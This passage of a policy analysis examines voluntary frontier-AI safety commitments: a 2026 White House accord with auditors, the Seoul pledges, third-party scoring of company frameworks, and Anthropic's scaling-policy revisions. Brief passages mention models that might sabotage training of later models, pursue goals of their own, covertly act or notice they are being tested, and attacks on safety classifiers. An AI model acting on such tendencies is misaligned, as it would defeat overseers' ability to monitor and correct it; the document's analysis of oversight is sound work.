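This closely resembles how large companies oversee their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside audit firm and an audit committee. It is also easier to check than much of the 2023 text, because a pledge to have a board committee for AI safety is more definite than a pledge to "advance privacy".

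But the four points mostly address who should check the controls and leave open how good the controls must be. They set no capability thresholds and don't commit any company to holding back a dangerous model. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of these steps in some form or had previously promised to. As in 2023, it will be hard to tell which steps the companies take because of the accord and which they would have taken anyway.

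The board committee may prove the most useful of the four. Duball recounts that on the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Staff with such concerns need to reach someone who can overrule the executives responsible for the product. An independent committee lets them do so, provided the internal team passes on the warning and the directors are willing to delay a release.

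### "Morally binding"

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies "understand that they have to self-police". The accord creates no legal duty, and the White House announced no means of enforcing it. The signatories accepted in the text that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, and Zuckerberg told reporters, "this is a start".

The voluntary codes of the Cadbury tradition usually had the prospect of legislation behind them, but that prospect was weak for this accord. Earlier on the day of the signing, Trump had promised that the government would not limit the development of AI or support calls for "guardrails". Congress was at an impasse, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had made the House's earlier proposals obsolete. A company that breaks the accord might annoy the president, which could matter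 to it a good deal. But Trump had mainly made clear that he didn't want new rules, so companies knew less about the conduct he wanted than investors had known about what Japan's FSA wanted from them.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord as a path toward self-regulation but warned that it left questions about the governance of frontier AI unanswered. Others thought self-regulation was the problem. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the consequences of incidents like the recent hacks would grow as models improved. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

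In October Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has done more than anyone did to follow up on the 2023 commitments. By the middle of the month it had told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But the task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it would have to rely on publicity or on other agencies to act on that warning.

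### Deadlines for auditors and standards

The accord had no dates. On 3 December 2026 the task force met the six companies, and the White House then published the first deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists:

| Deadline | What each company has committed to |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models, appoint an outside auditor, and publish a plan with dates for its technical controls |
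| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum in-house standards for those controls, and aim for an independent board committee to meet and check whether the company is keeping to the accord |

These dates make it easier to check whether companies are keeping to the accord. On 1 January anyone can ask Meta whether it has an auditor, and a refusal to answer would be informative. The commitment on board meetings is weaker, because a company that promised only to "aim" for a meeting can miss the date without breaking its promise.

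The companies must hire auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards, which is an odd order. An auditor compares what a company does with the standards it is supposed to meet. If the company hasn't set those standards yet, it may well ask its new auditor to help, and the auditor would later be judging controls it had helped design. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

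### Who chooses the auditor

The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies will "hire an external auditor". Each company therefore chooses its own auditor and, presumably, pays it. Neither the four points nor the December deadlines give auditors a right of access to unreleased models, internal test results or the staff who ran the tests. Unless the companies agree on common terms, each will settle its auditor's access in its own contract. The auditor reports to the board committee, and the published terms don't require anyone to make the report public.

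Companies also pay the firms that audit their accounts, so payment alone does not make an audit worthless. But American law adds protections for audits of listed companies. The auditor's opinion is public, outside bodies write the accounting and auditing standards, and a regulator inspects the auditors. Audits still fail sometimes. The accord is structured like a financial audit but lacks those protections.

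Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticizes the accord for not defining who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She runs a company that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but her argument doesn't depend on that. Suppose one evaluator quotes $3 million and asks for three months, access to a model before its release and interviews with the safety staff. Another offers to review the company's written policies in three weeks for $200,000. A company could keep its promise by hiring either, and the cheaper evaluator is less likely to find anything that would delay a product.

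Competition would then push other evaluators in the same direction. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by an auditor, argues that a credible audit market protects careful auditors from rivals who would undercut them. Desai suggests minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, outside review of auditors' work and reports that make clear what the auditor left out. She also wants audits to stay affordable for smaller developers.

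Disputes over evaluators' independence extend beyond their ties to the companies. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has long treated AI as a grave risk. The criticism may be sincere, but it could also give a company a respectable excuse to pass over an evaluator known for being strict.

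Even a well-chosen auditor may not be able to do the job. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. An auditor trained in accounting can confirm that a company ran the test it promised and that the right manager approved the result, but judging whether the test would have caught the danger takes a different kind of specialist. Desai thinks both are necessary, and cites a new service that combines a standard examination of controls with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter. Repetition matters because an audit of a model provides little information about the version that replaces it.

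Some signatories had recently backed stronger arrangements. Amodei had proposed that companies give outside evaluators "employee-like access" so that they could check whether the companies were keeping their commitments. OpenAI supported a bipartisan House bill that would require frontier developers to admit such evaluators. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), published two weeks before the signing, reports both positions. The accord requires less, but Anthropic and OpenAI can still give their auditors that access voluntarily, and whether they do would be a fair test of how sincerely they held those positions.

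An auditor with that access could watch a company's staff run a safety test, which is a more direct check than the FRC could make from investors' reports. But the FRC published its results, while a bad result under the accord could be known only to the company's board.

### A standards body for the industry

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published an essay proposing a standards body led by the United States and modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. According to Rubio-Licht, CNN reported on 14 September that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release. Hassabis's essay had prompted the talks, which began before that month's public alarm about AI.

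Such a body could solve part of the problem with auditors. If the companies fund it jointly and it assigns the testers, no company can choose a lenient one. It could also apply the same tests to every model, so customers and governments could compare Google's result with OpenAI's. The companies would still have considerable influence over the tests, and the largest might prefer tests that their smaller competitors can't afford.

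The comparison with FINRA is less encouraging on enforcement. FINRA can fine a firm or expel it, and because American law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to belong, expulsion can put a firm out of business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees FINRA and approves its rules. An AI company that left a voluntary body, or failed its tests, could keep selling its models.

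Clayton knows this system well, since he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that, under the White House's plan, he may permit the industry to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. But a task force without statutory authority cannot make companies join such an organisation or punish them for leaving. Congress would have to pass a law for that.

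Musk suggested another arrangement in September, in which AI companies, including some Chinese ones, would test each other's models before release. Rivals have an incentive to find faults, which an auditor that wants its contract renewed may lack. But they also have an incentive to exaggerate those faults, and a company might hesitate to give a competitor access to its best model.

Miranda Bogen, who directs the governance lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", including standards of measurement, a duty to fix deficiencies, a clear division of responsibilities and a way to tell relevant outsiders when a model fails a safety check. The accord divides responsibilities and leaves the company's own directors to make sure that problems get fixed. It does not require the directors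 to tell anyone if they decide to release a model that has failed a check.

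## The Seoul commitments and the frameworks companies published

The White House pledges of 2023 had no deadlines. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had accepted a new set of promises. The one with a deadline was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France held in February 2025. After that, anyone could check whether a company had published one.

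At the first of these summits, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four major developers had made a promise that was harder to check, agreeing to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute pre-release access. When the magazine asked the responsible government department whether voluntary commitments were enough, the department answered that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

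### What the companies promised

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each company agreed to:

1. assess the risks of its frontier models before releasing them and, as appropriate, before and during training;
2. set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced it, and explain how it chose them;
3. describe the precautions that will keep risks below those thresholds;
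4. set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and not develop or deploy the model at all if no precaution can bring the risk back down.

The companies also promised to assign staff and resources to this work, to be open about how they carry it out, and to explain what part, if any, outsiders play in checking it. They reaffirmed a list of current best practices that repeats the eight White House commitments of 2023 almost item by item.

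The promise to hold back a dangerous model goes further than anything in the White House pledges of 2023 or 2026, and it has no exception for a company whose competitors are less careful. Other parts of the text give companies a lot of discretion. Companies set their own thresholds, with input from their governments "as appropriate". They may keep information private if they judge that publishing it would increase risk or reveal too much about their business. The commitments also cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company slightly behind the leaders could argue that none of its models are covered. The first White House pledges had a similar gap.

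The Seoul commitments contain about half of a "comply or explain" rule. Companies may change their approach as the science develops, but they must publish the change and their reasons. This applies to all the numbered promises, including the one about holding back a dangerous model. However, no clause requires a company to explain why it missed the deadline or why its framework leaves out something it promised. The 2012 UK Stewardship Code did ask signatories to explain such omissions.

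This unfortunately gives companies a reason to avoid setting precise thresholds. A company that publishes a precise threshold for help with biological weapons and relaxes it a year later owes the public an explanation, while a company that never set one has no change to explain.

### Twenty signatories and twelve frameworks

More companies joined after the summit. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that officials added names to the list on 7 February 2025, just before the French summit. The best record of what all the signatories then did is METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list by a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and that introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, the 20 signatories stood as follows:

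| Status | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a framework (12) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published something narrower or more general (2) | IBM, Samsung |
| Published no framework (6) | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

IBM had summarized its existing AI governance without specifically addressing severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. By June 2026, Mistral and Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai) had still not published a framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI.

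The summit probably led some companies to publish. It can't explain the frameworks Anthropic and OpenAI already had in 2023. But METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covered three frameworks in its first edition, in August 2024, and twelve in its December 2025 edition. It is hard to think of another reason why a South Korean internet company (Naver), an Emirati technology group (G42) and a small American developer of coding models (Magic) would all have written frameworks within about a year.

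Signing made no visible difference among Chinese companies. 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu signed, but none of them had published a framework by the end of 2025, and neither had DeepSeek or Alibaba, which did not sign. The Future of Life Institute suggests that Chinese developers make few voluntary commitments partly because they look to their own government's laws, technical standards and draft rules. Japan's regulator likewise seems to have influenced domestic investors more than foreign ones. A company may have little reason to fear disappointing another country's government. But this can't be the whole explanation, since neither Mistral, a French company, nor Inflection, an American one, published a framework.

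### What the frameworks cover

METR also recorded which common elements each of the twelve frameworks contained:

| Element | Frameworks that have it | Frameworks that lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | None |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
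| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

Every company described safeguards, but only six had capability thresholds together with conditions for halting both release and development: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All 20 signatories had promised to say what they would do if a model became too dangerous.

A framework can lack capability thresholds without breaking the Seoul promise, because the text also lets companies define thresholds in other ways, such as by estimates of risk. Cohere's framework, which still counts as one of the twelve, is harder to defend. It had no capability thresholds and no conditions for halting anything, and it dealt with harms such as malware and illegal discrimination, although the companies had promised frameworks "focused on severe risks".

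### Scoring the frameworks

The table shows only whether a framework covers a subject, and even a single weak sentence counts as coverage. In December 2025, a team of risk-management researchers scored the quality of that coverage in the same twelve frameworks, using 65 criteria they derived from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They grouped the criteria under four equally weighted headings and, within each heading, gave more weight to the criteria they thought most important.

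Each framework could score from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard) on each criterion. A framework got 25% if it addressed a point partially, with few details, and 50% if it gave decent information but left important gaps. The researchers gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". One researcher scored most of the criteria, a second scored those on governance, and two others then reviewed all the scores for consistency.

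Anthropic came first with 34%, ahead of OpenAI with 33%. G42 had 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%.

| Part of the framework | Median | Highest score | Best existing practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
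| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

For the last column, the researchers took the highest score any company had earned on each criterion and added these up using the same weights. A company that adopted every best practice already in use would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. Companies can fairly blame the immaturity of the field for much of the gap between 54% and 100%, since nobody had yet written anything better, but not for the gap between 18% and 54%, because a competitor had already published each of the missing provisions.

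The widest gap was in governance, which includes who makes decisions, who oversees them and whether outsiders audit the company. Companies can close some of this gap without a scientific breakthrough, for example by naming the person who decides whether to release a model.

Some provisions were missing from every framework. No company stated how likely a severe harm would have to be before it refused to accept the risk. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses, but gave no acceptable probability. No company set a proper numerical standard for its safeguards, such as a rule that attempts to trick a model into giving dangerous help must fail 99% of the time. Every company also scored zero on whether it had promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. Such a promise would be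 useful for the auditors whom six companies must appoint under the White House accord.

### "May" and "might"

The weakest wording often appeared where a company would have to give something up. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if a risk was "material and unjustifiable". Google DeepMind listed safeguards that its response to a dangerous capability "may include". Under Anthropic's framework at the time, the company "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer had reached the same capability without equivalent safeguards.

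Some discretion is reasonable, because a company writing in 2025 couldn't know which safeguards would work best against the attacks of 2027, and a rigid list could tie it to obsolete ones. But a company can't break a promise that it "may" do something. xAI would be acting consistently with its framework whether it shut down a dangerous system or left it running. Outsiders therefore can't use the framework to predict which it would do, though such predictions are one of the main reasons to read such a document.

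The researchers gave no company more than 50% for the firmness of its commitment to halt development. Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI each scored 50%. Meta said clearly that it would stop if it couldn't reduce a critical risk, but it counted a risk as critical only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival's model could already do the same damage, Meta's arguably would not meet that definition.

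xAI also provides the clearest example of a commitment that became weaker. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. It released a new model, Grok 4, in July 2025, and the model's results on tests of cyberattack skills exceeded the thresholds in the draft. The final framework, which xAI released in August, no longer contained them. A company is entitled to revise a draft, and xAI may have had good technical reasons, but the order of events looks bad. Under the Seoul text, a company that changes its approach should publish its reasons. xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results, although its framework promised to share such results.

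### What a low score means

Like the FRC's tiers and the White House scorecard, these scores reflect only what companies wrote. Amazon got the highest score for security measures, 74%, after describing them over nearly three pages. It earned those points for the description, though its security may well be the best of the twelve. The researchers also did not judge whether a threshold was in the right place, so a company could earn credit for a clear threshold that it had set far too high.

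The standard is also deliberately demanding. Nuclear operators have had decades to develop their procedures, while the oldest AI framework dated from 2023. The comparison between companies is more informative than the absolute scores, and Anthropic's 34% does not mean that it did a third of what it should have done to keep its models safe. Even in that comparison, readers might reasonably want a second opinion on G42, because the researchers' own organisation had helped to write its framework.

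If companies started competing on such scores, the scores might rise as quickly as the FRC's grades did. An AI company could triple its score by copying provisions from its rivals, and a competent lawyer could do most of that in a week. Better wording would still help by giving outsiders something definite to check. But the score would rise long before anyone knew whether the company was keeping its written commitments.

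### The index of July 2026

On 7 July 2026, WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the leading AI companies had weakened their safety commitments. Both drew on the Future of Life Institute's index, which covers much more than frameworks.

The Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using public documents, test results, press reports and a survey that five of the nine answered. It organised this evidence into 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies on the American A to F scale, and the institute averaged their grades. Not every expert graded every area, and each decided how much weight to give the indicators.

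| Company | Signed at Seoul | Published a framework | Grade for frameworks | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C− | D+ |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D | F |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | D− | D− |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D− | D− |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | F |

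The experts gave companies little credit for signing the commitments without publishing a framework. Z.ai, which signed, got the same grade for frameworks as Alibaba, which did not, and Mistral got the same grade as DeepSeek. Publishing a framework did not guarantee a good grade either. The experts found that xAI had not named anyone with the authority to act on its thresholds, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

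News coverage focused on the index's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. In some cases, whether they would pause now depended on what their competitors did. One expert wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

There is a real argument for such conditions. If a rival has already released an equally dangerous model without safeguards, a company that holds back its own may lose customers without making anyone much safer. But every company can use this argument at the same time. Suppose two developers each promise strict safeguards unless the other relaxes them. One decides, perhaps wrongly, that the other's new model is comparable and less well protected, and relaxes its own safeguards. The other can then cite that decision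 to relax its own. Both have followed their frameworks, but they no longer have the safeguards they originally thought necessary.

It is less clear that the four companies broke the commitments they made at Seoul. The promise to hold back a dangerous model made no exception for competition, so a competitor clause is hard to reconcile with it. But the same text allowed companies to change their approach if they gave reasons, so a company that published and explained its new policy could say it had complied. If that reading is right, the Seoul commitments allow a company to weaken its safety policy as long as it explains why.

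The claim that four companies weakened their pledges is an expert judgment rather than a measurement. In the index's discussion of frameworks, a single expert made the points about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The pledges were also weaker to begin with than the word "retreat" might suggest, since Anthropic's framework, before its 2026 revision, had earned only half marks for its commitment to halt.

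Axios cautions that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its experts are prominent critics of the industry. Some of the 37 indicators reflect the institute's own position. One records whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence, and another whether it answered the institute's survey. These two indicators can't account for a failing grade, but a company that disagrees with the institute starts at a small disadvantage.

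Anthropic and OpenAI had the best frameworks in both the index and the 2025 scores. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the Future of Life Institute took its framework indicators, and some of its evidence, from the organisation behind the earlier scores. Meta scored one point higher than Google DeepMind when researchers read only the frameworks, because Google's wording was more discretionary. Google was well ahead in the index, which also counted work such as safety research and outside testing. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing what companies have promised, while the index is more useful for comparing what they have done.

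Even the second comparison depends heavily on what companies disclose. For example, the institute lists Anthropic's framework as substantially implemented based on Anthropic's answer to the survey. The institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify what companies tell it, and that it could not assess how much they invest in protecting model weights because they rarely publish this. Wang and colleagues had the same difficulty with the White House pledges.

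### Mistral's missing framework

Mistral, the leading European developer, signed the Seoul commitments and came last in the index. Its framework was due in February 2025, but it had still not published one by June 2026. When Axios reported the grades, Mistral replied that the index penalized open-source developers. It releases its models' weights, so the businesses that use them can adapt them and build in their own safety controls. It added that it is also risky for a few companies to decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone else.

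Mistral has a point about the index. Outsiders can examine an open model far more thoroughly than one they can reach only through a company's website, and a grading system designed around closed models may give too little credit for that. But the reply is a weak defense of having no framework, because the Seoul text makes no exception for open models, and Meta published a framework even though it had also released the weights of its main models. The case for setting a threshold in advance is, if anything, stronger for an open model, because a developer can't recall the weights after thousands of people have downloaded them.

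A better defense would be that Mistral's models are not advanced enough to count as frontier models under the Seoul definition. That may be true, but then it is unclear what Mistral promised when it signed.

Either argument could have been a respectable explanation under comply or explain. If Mistral had published a page in February 2025 explaining why it would not write a framework, customers and governments could have judged its reasons and might have agreed. The Seoul text did not call for such a page, and Mistral's argument became public only more than a year later, when a journalist reported the company's grade.

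### The Hiroshima questionnaire

Safety frameworks are hard to compare partly because every company chooses its own headings. In February 2025, the G7 countries introduced a voluntary reporting framework as part of their Hiroshima AI Process. Developers of advanced AI answer a common questionnaire, and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes the answers in full, so readers can compare two companies' answers to the same question. The questions cover seven areas, including risk assessment, security, transparency and incident handling.

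Only three of the nine leading developers in the index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had submitted answers, according to the Future of Life Institute. Meta, xAI and Mistral had not, although they are based in G7 countries. The other three are Chinese, and China does not belong to the G7.

There is less evidence about how good the answers are. The institute describes all three submissions as substantive, but this indicator measures only whether a company took part. In September 2025 the OECD published a comparison of the answers, which the institute calls one of the first of its kind. A comparison can show that one company describes its security in detail and another avoids the question, but someone still has to check whether the description is true.

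The three companies that answered also received the three highest grades in the index. Answering counts toward the grade, but it is only one of 37 indicators, so it can't explain much of the difference. More likely, companies with safety teams and published test results find the questions easy to answer, and those with little to report prefer not to respond. The questionnaire therefore provides the most information about companies that were already the most open.

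## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the pause it dropped

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first safety framework of any frontier AI developer, in which it promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. It withdrew that promise in February 2026 and explained why at length. Anthropic keeps every version of the policy on its website, with dated notes on what changed.

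### Safety levels and the promise to pause

In the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised stricter safeguards against misuse and theft as its models became more capable. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It described ASL-2 and the stricter ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it didn't yet know what models several generations away would need.

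Anthropic's policy committed it to pause development and deployment if a model was going to reach the next level before the safeguards were ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

Anthropic (2026) lists what it had hoped its policy would achieve. Its own staff would treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and other companies would adopt similar policies, which might later inform laws. When a model reached a threshold, Anthropic would have evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act too. It also recognized that it probably couldn't build the safeguards for the most dangerous models alone, and hoped governments would be helping by then.

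### The exception for competitors

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes a narrow exception in the 2023 policy. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if "a clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and if Anthropic's own AI could help prevent it. A competitor that was merely careless would not have qualified.

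In October 2024, version 2 made the exception much wider. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. The other developer no longer had to be a bad actor, and no catastrophe had to be near. Anthropic said it would then also press the US government to regulate. From then on, the promise to pause depended on what competitors did. Anthropic put this condition in a footnote, and many readers took the promise to be absolute.

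Anthropic relaxed several other rules in the same revision. For example, it extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six because the shorter interval had led to rushed tests. It also published a list of its departures from the first version of the policy. One round of tests had finished three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Outsiders could not check that judgment, but Anthropic had disclosed more than British companies that claimed full compliance with their governance code while departing from it.

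### What the policy changed

In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for the models it thought needed them. They included classifiers, programs that read users' requests and the model's answers and block content that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic says it developed these to comply with the policy. It also says it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution when tests were inconclusive about whether a model had passed a threshold. Anthropic could have used the inconclusive tests as an excuse to do nothing, so its precaution is the best evidence that the policy affected its conduct.

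Outsiders have attacked the classifiers through Anthropic's bug bounty, a program that pays people for finding weaknesses, so we don't have to take Anthropic's word that they exist. But the claim that it built them because of the policy comes from Anthropic itself. Some other companies have since introduced similar classifiers, perhaps following Anthropic's example, or perhaps because any careful developer would have built them by then.

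There is better evidence that the policy influenced other companies' documents. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and Williams and Freund agree that many companies modelled theirs on Anthropic's.

Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in the same month it activated the safeguards. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning expert employees working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that someone who wanted a weapon was more likely to trick a released model into helping. The argument is reasonable, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it a year earlier.

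Anthropic says ASL-3 came at a reasonable cost. This episode therefore shows that Anthropic would spend money and effort to keep its promise, but not that it would hold back a model while competitors released theirs.

### Version 3.0

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It made five main changes:

1. It separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry.
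2. It removed the language that committed it to pausing if it could not keep risks acceptable.
3. It began to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with progress updates. It calls these public goals, not "hard commitments".
4. It promised a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its released models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks. Each report must assess the overall risk and explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify it.
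5. It promised an outside review of a Risk Report, but only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out important information.

The separation of plans from recommendations is easiest to see in the current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026):

| If a model could | Anthropic plans to | Anthropic recommends that every developer |
|---|---|---|
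| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of these kinds | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers | Make the same argument for well-funded groups |
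| Sabotage important work, such as the training of later models | Describe the model's abilities, its monitoring and the risk in Risk Reports | Make a strong argument that the model will not do so |
| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Do security research, log all critical development work, and test its models and safeguards more thoroughly | Make a strong argument that neither top states, nor its own staff, nor the model itself will cause a catastrophe |

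For automated research, the most dangerous ability in the table, Anthropic's own plan lists activities, such as logging all its development work. Its recommendations list results, such as being able to show that a foreign government couldn't steal the model. Under version 3.4, Anthropic could continue if it had carried out its own plan, even if it hadn't achieved the results it recommends.

The policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case for safety. It will also delay if all competitors with such models have strong safeguards and its own are worse. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so the company will seldom have a clear lead. It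 will also seldom have strong evidence about every competitor's safeguards. If a careless competitor is close behind, the policy does not commit Anthropic to any delay.

Williams and Freund describe this as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards, which it could weaken if competitors did not match them. Now it begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it is well ahead. On paper, both rules depend on what competitors do, but under the old one Anthropic had to justify doing less.

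The rewrite also removed a threshold that Anthropic was close to reaching. Under version 2.2, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that it was becoming harder to be confident of this. The rewrite came two weeks later and left only a higher threshold for AI research. The timing looks bad, as it did when xAI dropped thresholds that its new model had exceeded. In Anthropic's defense, it had disclosed the difficulty before changing the rule and had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

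### Goals and later revisions

The Roadmap goals vary in difficulty. By 2 April, Anthropic had achieved its goal of launching ambitious security research projects, which required only that it start them. Another goal was to find more ways around its own classifiers than all the participants in its bug bounty combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it built an automated system for this and met the goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The result was measurable, but Anthropic measured it itself. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic has planned a policy framework on the pace of AI development for January 2027.

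Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July:

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clarified the threshold for automated research, and stated that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May | Revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
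| 3.4 | 8 July | Narrowed the threshold for automated research, required disclosure of redactions, and reduced the number of staff entitled to see full Risk Reports |

The statement about pausing in version 3.1 adds nothing that outsiders can rely on, since any company may stop its own work. Version 3.2 matters more because it lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic created to help keep the company to its mission, ask for a review that the executives might prefer to avoid. Version 3.4 reduced internal scrutiny. Anthropic counts on employees who have read the full report to object if the public version misleads, but it now has to show the unredacted reports to only 200 employees, whereas all staff with regular clearance used to be entitled to them.

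The threshold for automated research needed the most revision. Anthropic considers it met if AI could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms in a year, a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

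Version 3.4 added that the threshold is not met if AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes. Anthropic reasoned that progress might then continue at the same rate rather than accelerate.

### A threshold in dispute

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August contains much more than a typical stewardship statement. Its argument about misaligned models is a series of numbered claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, so a critic can dispute a particular claim. A section on limitations gives reasons the claims could be wrong, for example that models may notice more often than Anthropic believes that they are being tested.

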